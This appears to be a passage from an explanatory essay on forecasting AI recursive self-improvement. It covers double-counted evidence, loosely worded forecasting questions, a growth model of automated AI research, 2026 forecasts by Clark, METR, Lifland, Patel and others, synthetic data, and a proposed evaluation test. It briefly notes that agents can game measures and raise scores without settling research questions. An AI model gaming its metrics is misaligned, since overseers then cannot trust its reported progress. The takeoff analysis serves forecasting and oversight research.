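Nine months at the new rate lowers log-perplexity by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A two-year backlog could explain this drop, even though it looks too large, if gw is right that the old rate was low partly because pretraining had stalled. The old rate would then be a poor measure of how much progress was waiting. Later models should help settle the question, because the curve should flatten again after a catch-up but stay steep if AI is speeding up research.

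### Counting the same evidence more than once

A forecaster can update a probability by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. For example, a 10% chance that an AI will build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028 is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9.

This person then reads that a company has trained a chatbot with an AI judge. Companies would use AI judges whether or not such a system were near, because they are cheap, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the forecast should stay at 10%. If the person mistakes the training for an early form of AI building AI, the ratio might seem to be 3, and the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. Two more articles about the same chatbot, each treated as new evidence, bring the odds to 27 to 9, or 75%.

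Even if the first article was strong evidence, the second and third should not have changed the forecast, because once a result is public, other outlets will cover it whatever it implies about 2028.

Strong evidence can be double-counted too. METR's estimate in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, surprised people who follow the subject closely. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by then. If a rival model had given this a 20% chance, the estimate would shift the odds toward the rival by a factor of more than five, which makes it far more informative than another report of an AI judge.

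But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate was also the biggest single reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also cited the estimate when he announced that he had changed his mind. Someone who updates on METR, then on the AI Futures Project, then on Patel has counted much of the same evidence three times. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people should have updated months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace.

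A single forecaster can make a similar mistake. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting automated coding gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges a possible subconscious bias towards existing views, despite an effort not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

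### Questions that resolve on a loose definition

A forecasting platform scores predictions against the written wording of a question. Suppose a question asks whether a leading company will "achieve recursive self-improvement" by the end of 2028, and doesn't define the term. A forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that an AI will build its successor unaided by then, and a 30% chance that the platform will accept any AI feedback in training, which companies already use. The right answer to the question is

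0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.405

or about 40%. A reader who sees that number on a chart may take it for the chance of an intelligence explosion, when three-quarters of it comes from the wording.

Loose definitions of recursive self-improvement often appear beside strict forecasts. In May 2026, Axios reported Jack Clark's prediction of an AI "fully training its successor". The article's next paragraph used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. A forecasting question that used this looser definition would have resolved as soon as it was asked, even though Clark's prediction was still open.

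Official ratings can have the same problem. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for self-improvement in November. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, "High" means that the model helps each researcher about as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, although the rating sounds like a milestone on the way to an explosion. A forecaster who had predicted the rating would deserve credit for knowing the framework, but the rating would be little evidence of whether progress was about to run away.

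### What an intelligence explosion needs

Models of an intelligence explosion hardly mention how developers label answers. They depend on how much research effort AI can supply and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A simple version is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of computing power. R is research effort and k is a constant. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for computers. The number β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves.

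Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers, or better ones, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes

k × A^(λ − β)

and progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Put another way, the returns to research effort, λ/β, must be above 1. This is the same condition as r > 1 in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r equal to 1 + λ − β.

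Today people still do part of the work. If AI supplies a share *p* of research effort and a fixed number of people supply the rest, a common way to combine the two is R = A^p × H^(1 − p), where H is human effort. The condition for acceleration is then

p × λ > β

With invented values of 0.5 for λ and 0.3 for β, AI has to supply more than 60% of the effort for software progress to accelerate. Each doubling of software quality takes 7% longer than the one before if AI supplies 40%, and 7% less time if it supplies 80%. Handing over the labelling might raise *p* from 0.40 to 0.45, which is still below the threshold. The formula also makes acceleration too easy, because it lets a lot of AI effort make up for a shortage of human effort. If only people can do some of the steps, those steps limit how fast the work can go.

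Forecasts also depend on growth in computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better methods make training 3 times as efficient. Together, these give about an 11-fold gain each year, or a tenfold gain every 11 months. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, their yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold, and a tenfold overall gain would take about 8 months. If computing power then stopped growing, a tenfold gain would take nearly 13 months, slightly longer than before AI sped up the methods.

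### How long would the returns last?

Nobody knows β well, and forecasts are very sensitive to it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, varied each of its assumptions in turn. Stronger diminishing returns to software improvement and slower automation as models get more capable delayed the predicted date most. Even with one set of assumptions, the model predicts that software will become between a thousand and a hundred million times as efficient by 2035.

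According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's work inside Anthropic later that year found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This supports forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but the evidence covers about a year at one company. Ideas could still get harder to find after another one or two tenfold improvements.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes roughly this objection in a conversation with Kokotajlo published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil describes a "software-only singularity" as a loop in which computing power and non-synthetic data stay roughly fixed while AI keeps finding better ways to use them. The loop has to run for many orders of magnitude before it stops, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance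 of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

A simple model by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, puts superintelligence about a year away if a software-only singularity happens. Lifland and colleagues also use this model. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether such a singularity will happen, so the model can't settle their argument.

Other frictions affect the speed of AI progress more than its direction. A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Genewein and colleagues say that growth in real systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, slowing well before it reaches a mathematical singularity. They say it is unknown at what point automated AI research would slow down.

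### What the forecasts of 2026 actually predict

*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a "60%+" chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The forecast is often repeated as a 60% chance that AI will train its own successor by then, but Clark's wording only requires a system that could plausibly do so. If a company had such a system but never let it try, because of the cost or the danger, Clark's forecast would be correct even though no AI had trained its successor.

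Clark also thinks an AI might train a successor from start to finish within a year or two, as a proof of concept using a model well behind the leading ones. That would satisfy the popular wording unless it specified the model's size. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Clark gave a 30% chance for 2027.

AI feedback plays almost no part in Clark's case. The evidence comes mostly from tests of research work, such as reproducing the results of published papers, where the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. In another test, agents fine-tuned small open models to do better on standard benchmarks. The best agents' versions scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for those trained by the companies' own researchers. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that most progress comes from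 routine engineering.

AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland moved his forecast for the "Automated Coder" from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is narrower than recursive self-improvement, because such a company might still need people to decide which experiments to run.

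By November, Lifland and colleagues were predicting a harder milestone much sooner. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their dates had moved in the opposite direction a year earlier, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation. METR's estimate concerned those speed-ups, which helps explain why one report moved the dates so far.

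Mowshowitz finds the new forecast a little too early, and gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a chance somewhat below 50%.

Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". Salvaggio quoted this as "a couple of months away", omitting the longer estimate and the word "possibly". Salvaggio did accurately report Patel's prediction that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

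Patel argues that AI has made astonishing progress in mathematics, where answers can be checked, and that AI research offers similar checks, such as whether a new method lowers a model's loss on unseen text. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Cindy Wu objects that defining a measure that a system can't game is most of the work. Patel replies with other measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. These would be harder to game than a familiar benchmark, but a good measure of the finished model doesn't show which experiment an agent should try next. Agents have so far been much better at raising a score than at settling an open research question.

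FAI's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. If it grows from 4,000 to 400,000, effort rises a hundredfold. With λ at 0.5, discoveries come ten times as fast at first, then start to slow because of β.

| Forecast | Number | What would make it true |
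|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | An AI that could plausibly build its successor with no human involved |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | About 2032 | AI does 99% of AI research and development |
| Lifland, before spring 2026 | Early 2032 | AI can replace human software engineers |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | AI can replace all of a company's human researchers |
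| Patel, November 2026 | A couple of years, possibly months | AI as good as the best human AI researchers |
| Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | AI as good as the best experts in every field |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 10–20% within three years | A software-only singularity |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50% within three years | The same |

Erdil also gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's 2030 date is for a different event, so the ten-year gap between the dates doesn't measure how much the two disagree. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave probabilities for the same event, which are easier to compare, and Patel wrote that both men agreed the difference between them was not huge.

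### Can synthetic data bring the dates forward?

A good argument that AI feedback affects forecasts more than slightly is that models need huge amounts of data, people have written a limited amount, and AI can write more.

In spring 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Synthetic Data in AI* that if synthetic data works at scale, a shortage of human text is much less of a limit, and models can keep growing as far as computing power and energy allow. Ball noted that model collapse had appeared in experiments with small, weak models, and thought better models would probably suffer less from it. Ball cited Constitutional AI as one example, but the 2022 experiment did not test whether synthetic data could replace missing human text.

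Easing a data shortage can affect a forecast much more than saving money on labels. Suppose a milestone needs four more years of progress at today's pace, but a lack of data would halve that pace after two years. The milestone would then take six years, or four if synthetic data removed the shortage completely. The forecast moves two years earlier even though progress never exceeds today's pace and no AI has become better at improving AI.

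In a January 2025 comment on LessWrong, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that much of the point of a reasoning model is to produce training data for its successor, since every problem it solves can become a worked example. This is the STaR loop on a much larger scale, and one of the routes to recursive improvement that Genewein and colleagues describe. It can speed up AI research if the problems include research problems, and if the next model can solve some that the last one couldn't. Solving more of the same problems would also fit Gwern's description, but each new model would soon have little left to learn from them.

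Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined factor of about 44. Data accounts for roughly two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the better datasets were built using a classifier, itself a small model, to predict which documents would be worth training on, so AI scores were already helping to choose data in a modest way.

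This supports half of the reply. Data matters a great deal, at least for small models, but Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a dataset without hurting performance, which they call a crucial question. In November, Patel described the study's main improvements as better filtering and better methods for producing synthetic data. The study supports the point about filtering, but the point about synthetic data goes beyond what it tested. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because they have room to learn from nearly everything.

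The falling log-perplexity of OpenAI's models is evidence against a hard limit on data, since pretraining could hardly have improved so fast if the company had run out of useful text. But the figures are for code, where software can check what a model writes, and they don't show how much of the training data was synthetic.

Outside such areas, the argument is far from settled. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out both sides. Davidson expects AI to discover more efficient ways of learning, noting that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the data needed to learn AI research doesn't exist yet, because it is in experts' heads or depends on experiments nobody has run. Reed thinks collecting it could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company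 that builds training environments for AI developers, says that too few experts are available to design them, and that a company that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Transformer also mentions guesses that generating data takes about 20% of AI companies' computing power. If generating data took none, the rest of their work would have at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much computing power. This is again a one-time gain, though more than 5%. The larger effect on timelines would come from data that lets models learn things they otherwise couldn't, and a forecaster who relies on this effect should say what those things are.

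### A question that separates the loops

A forecasting platform could avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" altogether and ask: before 1 January 2029, will an independent evaluator report that an AI system built a better successor than the previous system could have built with the same resources? The evaluator would test a company's newest system and the one before it under these rules:

1. Each system gets the same starting model, code, data and computing budget, and 60 days to train the best model it can.
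2. Nobody chooses experiments, edits code or selects results for either system.
3. The evaluator runs each system five times and scores the resulting models on tests that neither system has had access to.
4. The answer is yes if the newer system's models improve on the starting model by at least 20% more, on average, than the older system's do.

Fixing the numbers in advance matters more than their exact values. Either system may use AI judges and synthetic data, but a company that only replaces its human labels with AI ones would not count as a yes, because people would still be running the training. Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 would not count either, because people chose the priorities. A second question could cover that case by asking whether an evaluator finds that a year's progress was at least twice as fast as in 2024–25, with AI responsible for most of the increase. METR's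 main estimate of 1.9 times would fall just short of that threshold.

Starting with a small model would keep the test affordable, but a positive result would then establish only the proof of concept that Clark expects first. It also wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion had begun, because the next system's advantage might be smaller. To find out, the evaluator would have to repeat the test with each new generation and publish whether the advantage grows.
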